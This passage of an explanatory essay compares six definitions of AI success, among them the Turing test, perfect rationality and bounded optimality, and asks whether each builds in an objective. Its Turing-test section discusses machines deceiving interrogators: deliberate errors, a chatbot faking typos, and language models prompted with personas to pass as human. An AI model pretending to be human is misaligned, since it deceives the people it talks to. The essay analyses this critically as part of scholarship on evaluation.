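# Six definitions of success in artificial intelligence, and whether each builds in an objective

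## What a criterion of AI success is, and three ways it can contain an objective

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field whose researchers try to build machines that behave intelligently. A success criterion is a statement of the property that a machine must have, or have more of, for AI to count as a success. Researchers have proposed quite different criteria since 1950 and have never agreed on one. Under some, a machine has to pass for a person or pick up new skills quickly. Under others, it has to get the best possible score on some measure, which may come from a researcher, a designer or the people the machine serves.

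The choice of criterion affects what people work on. Russell and Subramanian call the target property P in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), and write that choosing which P to work on in a sense "determines the nature of the field." A theorist who has defined P can hope to design a system that provably has it. The theory connects to practice when real systems also have P, and the work is worthwhile only if people care about P.

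Genetics offers a parallel. The historian Ensmenger, writing about computer chess, recalls that after early geneticists adopted the fruit fly as their standard organism, the study of how traits pass between generations flourished and embryology was neglected. An unstated definition can have the same influence. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that AI researchers who lacked an agreed definition worked from unstated ones, and he cites their long fascination with beating humans at board games and video games.

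Six criteria differ enough from one another to repay comparison:

- Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which a machine tries to pass for a human under questioning.
- Perfect rationality, which Frank Ramsey put on a formal footing in 1931 and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s, requires an agent always to take the action with the highest expected utility, given what it has perceived.
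- Bounded optimality, a term that Eric Horvitz used in 1987 and Russell and Subramanian made precise in 1995, requires the best program that a given machine can run.
- Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, rate a machine by the reward it would earn across all computable environments, meaning every environment that a computer program could simulate.
- Chollet's 2019 criterion is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills.
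- Stuart Russell has argued since 2019 that a machine should count as successful to the extent that its actions achieve human objectives, which it has to learn about as it goes.

In his 2019 proposal, Russell complained that the field had gone wrong by equating intelligence with optimizing a given objective. To tell which of the six criteria this complaint applies to, we first need to know what it means for a criterion to contain an objective.

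### Agents, environments and scores

An agent is anything that perceives and acts, and its environment is whatever it perceives and acts upon. Russell and Subramanian's running example is an automated mail sorter, which scans the postcode on a letter, sends the letter to a delivery bin or a reject bin, and then gets the next letter. The sorter's agent function maps every sequence of letters it might have seen so far to an action. Its agent program is the code that produces this behaviour on a particular computer. Quite different programs can produce the same agent function. There are also agent functions that no program can produce fast enough on the computer at hand, which motivates bounded optimality.

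To judge one sorter better than another, somebody also has to supply a scoring function, a rule that turns what the machine does into a number or a verdict. Decision theorists call it a utility function. In reinforcement learning, where a machine learns by trial and error from numerical feedback, it is usually called a reward function. Russell and Subramanian give the sorter 1 for a letter in the right bin and 0 for a letter in the wrong one. They require only that a rejected letter score no lower than a misdelivered one. An environment and a scoring function together make a task environment.

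The score for rejected letters can decide which of two sorting machines ranks higher. In an invented example, a correct delivery scores 1 and a misdelivery scores 0. Out of 100 letters, a cautious machine delivers 90 correctly, misdelivers 4 and rejects 6 that are hard to read. A bold machine guesses at those 6 and gets half of them right, so it delivers 93 correctly and misdelivers 7. Because it rejects nothing, it averages 0.93 per letter regardless of the rejection score. If a rejection scores 0.6, the cautious machine averages 0.936 and ranks first. If a rejection scores 0.2, its average drops to 0.912 and the bold machine ranks first.

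Nobody knows in advance which letters will arrive, so designers compare expected values. They take the score the machine would get in each possible environment, multiply it by the probability of that environment, and add up the results. In Russell and Subramanian's notation, the value of an agent function $f$ over a set of environments $\mathbf{E}$ is

$$V(f, \mathbf{E}) = \sum_{E \in \mathbf{E}} p(E)\, U(\mathit{effects}(f, E))$$

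where $p(E)$ is the probability of environment $E$, $\mathit{effects}(f, E)$ is the history of states that results when the agent acts in it, and $U$ is the scoring function. $U$ applies to the whole history, so a designer can also penalize slowness or waste along the way.

Russell and Subramanian place $U$ outside both the agent and its environment and use it to define the designer's problem. They say some machines may contain an explicit copy of $U$, but the framework doesn't require one. For example, a post office could assign a value of 0.6 to a rejected letter, use that value to choose between two sorting machines, and install one that doesn't contain the value.

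### Open, prescribed and pursued objectives

Someone who claims that a criterion "builds in an objective" may be making any of three claims, and they have different consequences.

A criterion contains an objective in the weakest way when it cannot be applied without a scoring function but leaves the content of that function to whoever applies it. This is an open objective. "Maximize expected utility" cannot be used to judge the two mail sorters until the post office decides how to score a rejection, and it would apply equally well to a saboteur who wanted every letter to go astray. Open objectives are common. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) collects some 70 definitions, 18 of them from AI researchers. Nine of those 18 contain the word "goal", but none of the nine specifies what the goal is.

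A criterion has a prescribed objective when it specifies what to score. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* scores a machine by how often an interrogator misidentifies the players when the machine takes part, compared with how often this happens when the players are a man and a woman. Someone who uses another measure, such as the usefulness of the machine's answers, is no longer applying Turing's criterion.

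Whether an objective is open or prescribed depends on where the content of the score comes from. An objective is pursued if the machine itself represents it internally and acts to achieve it. A criterion could require a machine to pursue an objective whether or not the criterion also fixes the content of the score.

A thermostat shows why "has a goal" is too loose a test for pursuit. McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, held that even machines this simple can be said to have beliefs. In a summary by the blogger gigasquid (2012), *7 John McCarthy Papers in 7 Weeks*, the thermostat has three beliefs (the room is too hot, too cold or OK) and one goal, that the room be OK. McCarthy considers it legitimate to ascribe mental qualities to a machine when doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone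 understand, predict or repair the machine. He gives six reasons for doing so, including that a program's current state is hard to observe directly and that simulating the program might take too long. He calls all six epistemological, meaning that they concern what observers can find out and express. A person can therefore have good grounds for ascribing a goal to a machine without having found any component that encodes it.

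The stricter sense of pursuit requires a representation of the objective that guides the machine's choices. A thermostat with a dial barely meets this requirement. The dial's position represents a target temperature, and a switch responds to the difference between that target and the room's temperature. The householder may judge the thermostat by both comfort and the heating bill, but no part of it represents the bill. It can do well or badly by the householder's standard while regulating only the temperature.

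In chess the score is explicit, since tournament rules award points for wins and draws. Many chess programs look ahead through possible moves and replies, assign a value to the positions they reach, and play the move that leads to the best value they can guarantee against a strong opponent. This is a pursued objective in the strict sense, but it need not match the tournament's score. Russell and Subramanian describe a program that finds the best move on the board by searching every line to the end of the game. It would still lose under tournament rules, because it ignores the clock and would run out of time.

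A second program might find the most similar position in a library of grandmaster games and copy the move. It would assign no value to positions and have no representation of winning, but the tournament would award it points by the same rules. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* gives an even simpler example, a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps both if the guess is right. With fair coins, an agent that always guesses "one" is right half the time, and no strategy does better. The agent therefore gets the highest possible expected reward, even though it never uses the reward signal.

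A criterion that needs a scoring function therefore doesn't necessarily require machines with goals, though in practice it may still lead designers to build them. Once the coins are biased enough, the constant guess is no longer the best strategy, and an agent that counts the results can do better. A designer who cannot foresee the situations a machine will meet has some reason to put the objective inside the machine and let it work out what to do. How strong that reason is depends on the available engineering methods, not only on the definitions.

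### Whether the objective is fixed

An objective is fixed when designers treat it as completely known and nobody revises it while the machine runs. Whether an objective is fixed does not depend on the distinctions above. For example, a post office can keep the same score for rejected letters all year or lower it in December, whether or not the sorting machine contains a copy of the score.

An objective can fail to be fixed in two ways, which are easy to confuse. The score itself can change, as when someone turns the thermostat's dial, or the score can stay the same while the machine's information about it improves. Russell's proposal about human objectives relies on the second. In its simplest version, a person's preferences don't change, and the machine starts out unsure of them and learns from what the person does.

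Legg and Hutter considered building a known goal into each agent but rejected the idea because it would limit every agent to one goal. Their agents instead receive a reward signal, and the goal is always to get as much reward as possible. They compare this with training a dog, whose goal may be fixed narrowly as getting more treats, while what it has to do for a treat varies with the trainer's wishes. By this reasoning, the same agent has both a fixed goal and a flexible one. Calling an objective "fixed" is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear whether the term refers to the instruction to maximize reward or to the events that produce reward.

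Four questions separate these possibilities for any criterion. With the mail sorter as the example, where the criterion is the highest expected score in Russell and Subramanian's framework, they run as follows:

1. What does the criterion score? Here it is the history of what happens to the letters.
2. Who supplies the scoring function? The designer does, presumably on the post office's behalf.
3. Can the objective change while the machine runs? No, since the designer specifies $U$ once, for whole histories.
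4. Must the machine represent the objective? No.

### Defining intelligence and setting a goal for a field

A person can accept a definition of intelligence and still reject it as a goal for AI research. In an interview, *Defining Intelligence* (2017), Russell called intelligence the ability to act successfully and said that the economists' version, maximizing expected utility, is in some sense the right definition. But he called it "a nonstarter" as a target for AI. He argued that no computer can maximize utility even on a chessboard, which is a tiny and fully visible piece of the world. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (2023), a survey, treats perfect rationality as one of several possible goals for the field and likewise calls pursuing it futile, but notes that much of the debate in AI still centres on it.

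Turing declined to define thinking by the ordinary use of the word, which he said would reduce the question to an opinion poll, and proposed his imitation game in place of a definition. Chollet reads the game as a device in a philosophical argument and complains that people keep mistaking it for the goal of the field. He intends his own definition both to describe what intelligence is and to serve as a "North Star" that shows researchers which approaches are worth pursuing.

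A definition and a research goal need different evidence. Legg and Hutter concede that it is hard to argue that any definition is objectively the correct one, and they recommend theirs as concise, precise and general. A research goal must also be attainable and worth attaining. Russell and Subramanian therefore make three claims for bounded optimality: that it is desirable in real systems, that people can construct programs that provably have it, and that AI can usefully be characterized as the study of it. They expect little dispute over the first claim and spend most of the paper on the second. They say only that the third may or may not stand the test of time.

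A field can also have more than one aim. Jordan and Russell, in *Computational Intelligence*, describe AI both as an engineering discipline that creates intelligent machines and as an empirical science that models human intelligence. A scientist building such a model would want it to reproduce human mistakes, whereas most engineers would want to remove them.

Russell's later objection to what he calls the standard model depends on this same distinction. The standard model is the practice of building machines to optimize an objective that people supply and assume to be correct. Russell thinks it is perfectly reasonable to define human intelligence as success in achieving one's own objectives, but that it was a mistake to apply this definition to machines and try to build ones that meet it.

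## The Turing test: success as being taken for a human

Turing's criterion starts from a guessing game played by three people. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y and has to work out which is which. The interrogator can ask either of them anything, and they type their replies so that their voices can't be recognized. The man tries to make the interrogator guess wrong, while the woman tries to help the interrogator, probably best by telling the truth. Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" as when the game was between a man and a woman.

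Typing also keeps appearance and physical abilities out of the contest, while letting the interrogator bring up almost any subject. In Turing's specimen questions and answers, the hidden player declines to write a sonnet, solves a small chess problem and, after a pause of about 30 seconds, adds 34957 to 70764 and gets 105621. The correct sum is 105721. Turing doesn't remark on the error, but he later considers the objection that a machine's "deadly accuracy" in arithmetic would give it away. He replies that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes to confuse the interrogator.

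Most readers have since taken the game to be about telling a human from a machine, ignoring the question of sex. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Hayes and Ford called this version the species test and the original the gender test. They thought the original rather clever, because an interrogator comparing a man with a woman has no reason to look for signs of a machine.

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about $10^9$ would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. People have long mistaken these figures for a pass mark. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) notes that later interpreters often put the threshold at about 67% to 70% correct identifications, and Hayes and Ford misreport Turing as wanting a machine that succeeds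 70% of the time in conversations of about ten minutes. But Turing's figures are part of a forecast, as *Who are you?* (2026) points out. His criterion compares how often the machine fools the interrogator with how often a man does. If men fool the interrogator in 40 games out of 100, a machine that does so in 30 out of 100 would fulfil the forecast but fall short of the criterion.

### What Turing claimed for the game

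Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was "too meaningless to deserve discussion". The game gave him a question that an experiment could answer. He wanted to know whether one could imagine a digital computer that would do well at it, so the weakness of computers in 1950 did not matter to him.

Turing did not say that thinking consists of doing well in the game. *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley* argues that commentators turned his game into a test, and the test into an operational definition, which identifies a property with the outcome of a procedure. Turing himself refers to "our test" when he answers an objection about consciousness, and elsewhere to "our criterion for 'thinking'", so the paper isn't quite right that he was always careful to speak of "the game". He compares the game to an oral examination, which shows whether a student understands a subject or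 has "learnt it parrot fashion". Examiners treat good answers as evidence of understanding without needing to believe that understanding consists of giving them.

Turing did not claim that every thinking machine would win the game. A machine might do something that should be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. Turing called this objection "a very strong one" and answered only that it need not worry anyone if some machine can play the game satisfactorily. He pointed out that a man pretending to be a computer would do very badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once. Passing is therefore a sufficient sign of thought, but failing shows little.

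Turing treated the imitation game as a goal. Near the end of his paper, he wrote that the problem was to find out how to program machines to play it. He estimated that about sixty people, working steadily for fifty years at his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, might finish the job. He hoped for a quicker method, and suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it.

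### A verdict as the score

Turing prescribes the scoring rule, but each interrogator reaches a verdict by unwritten standards. It is hard to say whether the objective is fixed, because those standards change over the years even though the rule does not.

Hayes and Ford give examples of the drift. In the 1960s, some people found conversation with ELIZA quite human, although it was a simple program that mostly turned users' own sentences back into questions. In the early 1990s, judges in the Loebner prize competition tried to tell chat programs from people, and they could identify a program at the first hint that it resembled ELIZA. Some judges also took a woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-made, informative paragraphs. A program could pass in one decade and fail in the next without any change in its behaviour.

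The Turing test does not specify an objective for the machine. A system that reproduced human replies closely enough, as language models learn to do from human text, might pass without representing the interrogator's beliefs. In practice, though, the easiest way to pass is to try to influence those beliefs, because the interrogator is likely to ask the machine whether it is human, and it would fail if it answered truthfully.

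Hayes and Ford consider what a good player would have to do. They cite research by the linguist Robin Lakoff, who found that American women use a wider range of colour words than men and will distinguish crimson from scarlet where a man says "red". A man who wants to pass for a woman has to know that this habit is a sign of femininity, use it deliberately, and be ready to debate a colour such as magenta if his opponent challenges him. In the species test, a machine likewise has to hide any inhuman talents and persuade the judge that its human rival is the machine. Hayes and Ford conclude that the test calls for "an artificial con artist". One winner of the Loebner competition was programmed to mistype a word sometimes and then backspace to correct it at human speed, which is much easier than building a mind that makes typing errors.

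### The experiments of Jones and Bergen

Large language models have made it possible to run the game as a serious test. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran two preregistered experiments, meaning that they recorded their plans and predictions in advance. The experiments had 126 and 158 participants and produced 1,023 games in total. In each game, an interrogator held text conversations with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then had to say which was the person. Each participant played eight rounds, according to *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), which reuses the transcripts to test language models as judges.

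The machines were ELIZA, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. Jones and Bergen gave GPT-4.5 and LLaMa two sets of instructions. In both, they told the model that its goal was to convince the interrogator that it was human. In one, they also told it to adopt the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives the share of games in which interrogators picked the machine as the human.

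| Machine | With persona | Without persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | – | 21% |
| ELIZA | – | 23% |

An interrogator who can't tell the machine from the human will choose the machine as the human half the time, so Jones and Bergen compare how often each model was judged human with 50%, rather than with how often a man passes as a woman. By this standard, both models passed when given the persona. LLaMa's rate did not differ significantly from 50%, and GPT-4.5's was significantly higher.

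Interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of games. If it had been indistinguishable from a person, they would have done so only about half the time. So there was a detectable difference, and interrogators mostly took it as a sign that the machine was the person. Turing's scoring rule rewards being taken for a human, which is not the same as being indistinguishable from one.

The persona result suggests that the score depends heavily on whether the machine's manner matches what interrogators expect of a stranger in an online chat. GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge and the same stated goal in both conditions, yet a description of how to behave doubled its score. If the score tracked intelligence, it is hard to see why a paragraph about slang and shyness should make so large a difference. In the persona condition, the experimenters themselves supplied much of the knowledge of what interrogators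 expect. Cameron Jones says in UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* that with the right prompts these models can show "the same tone, directness, humor and fallibility as humans".

I think keeping up a persona through five minutes of unpredictable questions is itself a considerable ability, and ELIZA could not follow such an instruction at all. A low score without the persona may only mean that the model did not display what it could do. The score is therefore a poor guide to differences in ability, because a change of instructions can move it by 37 points.

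The experiments also gave the models an objective to pursue, which Turing's criterion does not require. Jones and Bergen wrote the goal of convincing the interrogator into both sets of instructions, so the results can't show how much that goal contributed. They do show that the goal alone was not enough for either model to pass.

### Replications and disputes

*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in 2026. Neuroscience News' *Advanced AI Passes the Turing Test for the First Time* mentions fifteen-minute conversations as well as five-minute ones.

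For a separate test in Finnish, Segersven and Henttonen preregistered the prediction that judges would identify a language model more often than chance, on the assumption that the Finnish language and culture would make imitation harder. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that the judges did not, so the model passed by the preregistered criterion. In 36 games, the judges' final verdict was right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times.

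Thirty-six games is a small sample, though. Excluding undecided verdicts, the judges were right in 17 of 33 games, which is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere between about 35% and 67%. Hayes and Ford had warned about this problem in general. Psychology students learn early never to design an experiment that succeeds by detecting nothing, because a more searching test might have found something. When a machine passes, either it is intelligent or the judge did not ask good enough questions. The statistical objection doesn't apply to GPT-4.5's result, since 73% is a real effect, but its judges may still not have asked good enough questions.

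*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* raises that worry about two earlier studies, including Jones and Bergen's own work with GPT-4, and argues that such results show only that people can optimize a system for a very simple version of the test, one at which humans do badly. Inexperience with chatbots does not seem to explain why humans do badly. In the exit survey that *Inverse Turing Bench* describes, participants' accuracy had no consistent relationship with their self-reported knowledge of language models or with how often they used chatbots. Still, people who use chatbots often may have no practice at telling them apart from humans.

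A determined interrogator might do much better. French (2000) claims in *Peeking behind the screen* that no computer could pass a rigorous test unless it had experienced the world as people do. He would use "subcognitive" questions, which probe the associations between concepts that people build up over a lifetime without noticing. Models since trained on vast amounts of human writing may have picked up many of these associations without that experience. A five-minute conversation with an ordinary participant does little to test his claim.

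### Whether imitation is the wrong target

Hayes and Ford's deeper objection is that nobody should want to pass the test. They compare AI with the history of flight. For centuries people tried to build machines that flew like birds, which was sensible while birds were the only example and nobody knew which of their features mattered. Progress came when engineers stopped imitating birds and worked separately on lift, stability and control. The Wright brothers solved these problems one at a time, with box kites, launch catapults and vertical fins. Experimenters discovered the airfoil through artificial flyers, and only then could they recognize one in a gull's wing. Even now, no aircraft could pass for a bird, since none can land on a branch or scoop a fish from the sea.

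Russell and Norvig's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, makes the same comparison with pigeons, noting that aeronautical engineers do not define their goal as building machines that can fool other pigeons. The comparison is a stronger objection to imitation as an engineering goal than to imitation as a way of studying people, because a scientist studying people wants to explain the human details. Hayes and Ford doubt that building a replica is a sensible method even for that purpose.

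Hayes and Ford add that the test gives no credit for partial success. A player who is unconvincing in a tenth of what he says will nearly always lose, so the score gives researchers little guidance as they work towards passing. The recent experiments weaken this objection, since win rates from 21% to 73% at least rank the machines, but the persona result makes that ranking hard to interpret.

The usual defence is that Turing offered the test as a sufficient sign of thought and never told anyone to build towards it. This is correct about what he meant by the criterion, and it answers the complaint that the test excludes intelligent machines that are unlike us. It is less convincing as history, because Turing also estimated that about sixty people could do the programming needed to pass it. *The Turing Test Is Not A Trick* (Harnad, 1992) instead defends indistinguishability as a scientific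 criterion in its own right.

The two roles also conflict, because a sign is most trustworthy when nobody is trying to produce it for its own sake. *The flawed Turing test*, a forum post, applies Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to raise it. Its author was willing to bet that the first machine to pass would lack whatever quality the test is supposed to detect. A defender can answer by making the test stricter, with expert interrogators and much more time. But if French is right about what a strict test would demand, a machine would need something close to a human life to pass, and few engineers have a reason to build that. In *Moving Beyond the Turing Test* (2012), French therefore recommends computers that interact with people without imitating them.

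### The Turing Trap

In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that pursuing the wrong target also harms society. He starts from the claim that matching human intelligence has been the implicit or explicit goal of thousands of researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs since 1950. A machine that copies what a worker can do substitutes for the worker and lowers their wages and bargaining power, whereas one that lets the worker do something new complements them, and they remain indispensable. As machines take over knowledge that used to exist only in people's heads, whoever owns the machines gains economic power and then political power. A society could in principle share the proceeds of full automation, but people whose labour nobody needed would have little power to insist on it. Brynjolfsson's trap is a situation in which they cannot improve their lot.

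Brynjolfsson also argues that imitation wastes opportunities. He imagines that the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated every job in ancient Greece, including herding, pottery and chanting for the sick. The Greeks would have had unlimited clay pots and leisure, but no modern medicine. Most economic value since then has come from goods and services that did not exist at the time. He wants to replace the Turing test with benchmarks for what people can do with machines that they could not do alone.

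Brynjolfsson names three groups who favour automation, and Turing's test bears directly only on the technologists, who like to copy human abilities because they know that the task is possible. Managers automate because labour is their largest cost, and American tax law encourages this by taxing labour more heavily than capital. Both of these incentives would exist under any definition of intelligence. Brynjolfsson is also criticising more than the imitation game, since he counts progress in image and speech recognition as steps towards human-like AI. A system can replace someone who reads X-rays without being able to pass for that person in conversation.

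There is better evidence that the test shaped how researchers described their field. Hayes and Ford quote a 1993 textbook by Matt Ginsberg that defines AI as the enterprise of building a system that can reliably pass the test. They complain that this standard led people to dismiss expert systems, which apply specialist knowledge to a narrow domain, as failures because they worked only in that domain. Yet they concede that by 1995 researchers would hardly have taken seriously a colleague who declared the test an immediate goal. The early contests did not supply a clear research programme either. In *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, Shieber (1993) concluded that the Loebner competition had no clear purpose and that its design prevented any useful outcome.

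The distinction between replacing workers and helping them is also less firm than the argument requires. Brynjolfsson admits that most technologies do some of both, that the outcome depends heavily on how people deploy them, and that no official could sort them in advance. He therefore recommends broad measures such as equal tax treatment and support for training, and does not propose slowing the technology down. In a direct reply, *The Turing Transformation* (2023), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb go further and argue that automating a task can raise the value of other workers' skills and let more people do the rest of the job. Satellite navigation, for example, does not imitate a taxi driver, but it took away much of the advantage of drivers who had memorized a city's streets and allowed many people who had not to drive for a living.

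## Perfect rationality: success as maximizing expected utility

Turing's criterion compares a machine with a person, whereas perfect rationality compares the machine's action with the best action it could have taken, given what it had perceived. The best action is the one with the highest expected utility, and people are free to decide what has utility.

The distinction between choosing well and wanting the right things goes back at least to Aristotle, who wrote that "We deliberate not about ends, but about means." A doctor takes healing as given and works out how to bring it about. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) traces the modern criterion to this remark. In the seventeenth century, Antoine Arnauld added uncertainty by proposing that people choose the action with the highest expected value. In the eighteenth, Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with utility, a measure of what an outcome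 is worth to the person who gets it. Suppose someone with savings of £10,000 can bet on a fair coin, winning £11,000 on heads and losing everything on tails. The bet gains £500 on average, yet most people would refuse it. Bernoulli's theory can explain the refusal, because losing all one's savings may reduce utility by more than winning £11,000 would raise it.

The first definition of rationality in AI left out probability. John McCarthy in 1958 and Allen Newell in 1981 held that an agent should take any action it believes is guaranteed to achieve one of its goals. Russell and Subramanian write that if AI has had a theoretical foundation, this definition provided it. It suits a program that proves theorems or plans a route on a fixed map. It doesn't help a traveller decide when to leave for the airport, because no departure time guarantees catching the flight. Expected utility lets the traveller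 weigh a small risk of missing the flight against a three-hour wait at the airport.

In 1983 the computer scientist Jon Doyle proposed defining AI as the computational study of rational behaviour. Russell and Norvig's textbook, first published in 1995, presented the whole field as the design of rational agents. Some early researchers had tried to reproduce human thinking instead, but Russell says rationality was "the notion that won out".

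### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Bernoulli assumed that people have utilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive them from preferences. Their theorem concerns an agent that compares lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. In its modern form it has four assumptions, or axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
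- Transitivity: if the agent finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then it finds X at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it still prefers X when a coin toss decides whether it gets its choice or some third lottery Z. The same holds for any other odds, as long as the agent has some chance of getting its choice and some chance of getting Z.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it will give up Y for a gamble between X and Z if the chance of X is high enough, and will keep Y if the chance of X is low enough.

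An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function $u$ such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. For a lottery $L$ that gives outcome $x_i$ with probability $p_i$, the expected utility is

$$EU(L) = \sum_i p_i\, u(x_i)$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows how to assign utilities. Suppose you would rather go on holiday to Cardiff than Bangkok, and to Bangkok than Amsterdam, and we give Cardiff a utility of 1 and Amsterdam 0. To find Bangkok's utility, we adjust the odds of a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam until you are indifferent between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok. If the chance of Cardiff is then 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75. If we had chosen 5 for Cardiff and 1 for Amsterdam, Bangkok would get 4, which is also three quarters of the way up. The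 numbers measure how far apart the options are on one person's scale, so they can't be used to compare your enjoyment of Cardiff with somebody else's.

This theorem derives utilities from preferences. Cardiff gets a utility of 1 because you prefer it, not the other way round. An agent that satisfies the axioms therefore maximizes expected utility without doing anything further, since the function summarizes preferences it already has.

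### The definition for machines

Russell and Subramanian define a perfectly rational agent as one whose agent function is

$$f_{\mathrm{opt}} = \operatorname{argmax}_f V(f, \mathbf{E})$$

As before, $f$ is an agent function, $\mathbf{E}$ is the set of environments the agent might face, and $V(f, \mathbf{E})$ is the expected utility of the histories that $f$ would produce in them. $\operatorname{argmax}_f$ means the $f$ with the greatest value among all possible agent functions. If several tie, each is perfectly rational.

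An agent can be perfectly rational without knowing everything. Suppose a mail sorter reads a smudged postcode, and seven in ten letters with such a smudge belong in bin 1 and the rest in bin 7. A correct delivery scores 1, a misdelivery 0 and a rejection 0.6. Bin 1 has the highest expected score, 0.7, so $f_{\mathrm{opt}}$ sends the letter there and is still perfectly rational if the letter belongs in bin 7.

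Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities summarize the agent's own preferences, while Russell and Subramanian's utility function is part of the designer's problem, and the sorter may have no preferences at all. Because both uses are called "maximizing expected utility", people can easily go from judging a machine by a utility function to assuming that the machine has one.

### Right answers that come too late

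No real program meets this definition except in trivial environments, because working out the best action usually takes time and the world changes in the meantime. One trivial environment is Legg and Hutter's guessing game with two fair coins, where a program that prints "one" every time is perfectly rational.

In practice, AI researchers studied a weaker property that Russell and Subramanian call calculative rationality. A calculatively rational agent eventually returns the choice that would have been right when it started thinking. Researchers have built such systems, including some that evaluate influence diagrams, which are graphs of a decision with its uncertainties and payoffs. A calculatively rational chess program will choose the right move, but it may take $10^{50}$ times too long. If a tournament allows three minutes per move, that is more than $10^{44}$ years.

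An agent function also covers the time an agent spends thinking without acting, so this program has the same agent function as a player who sits still until the clock runs out. That function scores very badly under $V$, even though every move the program would eventually make is correct.

Faster code doesn't remove the difficulty in general. Russell and Subramanian call an agent function feasible for a machine if some program on that machine produces each action at the right moment. Feasibility is much more demanding than computability, which requires only that some program eventually produce the right output. The definition of $f_{\mathrm{opt}}$ doesn't depend on the machine, so the best function need not be feasible, and usually it isn't. Bounded optimality avoids this problem by comparing only programs the machine can run.

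The ideal also requires a great deal of information. In *Bounded Rationality*, Doyle (1997) says an agent needs a complete and consistent preference order and probabilities covering every possible contingency. A world described by only 50 yes-or-no facts has about $10^{15}$ possible states. Compact representations help, but Doyle thinks even these may not make the required information manageable.

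McCarthy started with the ideal because he wanted to establish what a program could do in principle before asking what it could do in practice. Russell and Subramanian think he was probably right for the early years, but they doubt that AI would have taken this path if researchers had already known how hard many such computations are. In 1987 Levesque and Brachman suggested keeping environments simple enough for a program to compute the right answer in time, which would make calculative and perfect rationality coincide. Doyle and Patil argued strongly against this in 1991. Russell and Subramanian complain that the theory gave so little guidance about speed that people who built systems often ignored it and worked by trial and error.

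### An open objective

The four questions have the same answers here as for the mail sorter. The criterion scores whole histories, whoever applies it specifies the scoring function once, and the machine need not represent that function. The definition allows any scoring function, and other fields use the same form with their own functions. According to Russell, control theorists minimize costs, statisticians minimize expected loss, and economists maximize the welfare of groups.

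The objective is therefore open, and this has a surprising consequence. If nobody states the utility function, the criterion excludes nothing.

Consider a mail sorter that drops every letter into bin 3, whatever the address. By the post office's score it is dreadful. But suppose someone wants to defend it as perfectly rational and may choose any utility function. The defender takes each environment $E$ in turn, works out the history that the sorter's agent function $f$ would produce there, and puts that history on a list. Every history on the list gets a utility of 1 and every other history gets 0. Because the probabilities of the environments add up to 1, the sorter's value is

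$$V(f, \mathbf{E}) = \sum_{E \in \mathbf{E}} p(E) \times 1 = 1$$

No history has a utility above 1, so no agent function can do better, and the sorter is perfectly rational under this utility function. The argument doesn't depend on bin 3 and works for any deterministic agent, including a rock. For a rock, the list would contain the histories in which it lies there.

Every deterministic machine is perfectly rational in the sense that it maximizes expected utility for some utility function, but almost none maximizes it for the post office's function. A researcher who wants to report success by this criterion therefore has to specify the utility function, the environments and their probabilities.

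### Putting limits on utility

People can violate the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, so the theorem isn't empty. Suppose a traveller with a ticket to Amsterdam pays £1 to exchange it for one to Bangkok, another £1 to exchange that for one to Cardiff, and a third £1 to get the Amsterdam ticket back. Her preferences seem to be circular, and she has lost £3 and holds the ticket she started with. Decision theorists call this a money pump and use it to argue that preferences should be transitive.

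The defender of the mail sorter can defend the traveller too. Perhaps the traveller values "Amsterdam after having held Cardiff" more than "Amsterdam at the start". These are different outcomes, so her preferences aren't circular. Her past is different each time she chooses, so she never faces exactly the same choice twice, and an observer who describes outcomes finely enough can never show that her preferences are inconsistent.

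Some redescriptions are reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a buyer who compares one pair of cars by speed, a second by safety and a third by beauty, and whose preferences may end up circular. John Broome would reply that if the comparison affects how the buyer sees a car, a full description of the option should include that fact, and if it doesn't, the car's desirability should stay the same from one comparison to the next. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović 2024) criticizes attempts to save the requirements of rationality by redrawing outcomes in this way. If a theorist may always redraw outcomes, transitivity avoids counterexamples only because it no longer rules out any pattern of preferences.

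A natural reply is to restrict what utility may depend on. Suppose it may depend only on the ticket and the money the traveller has at a given moment, and not on how she came to have them. Let $u(A, -3)$ be the utility of holding the Amsterdam ticket after paying £3, and so on for the other cities. If each exchange was an improvement by her own standards, then

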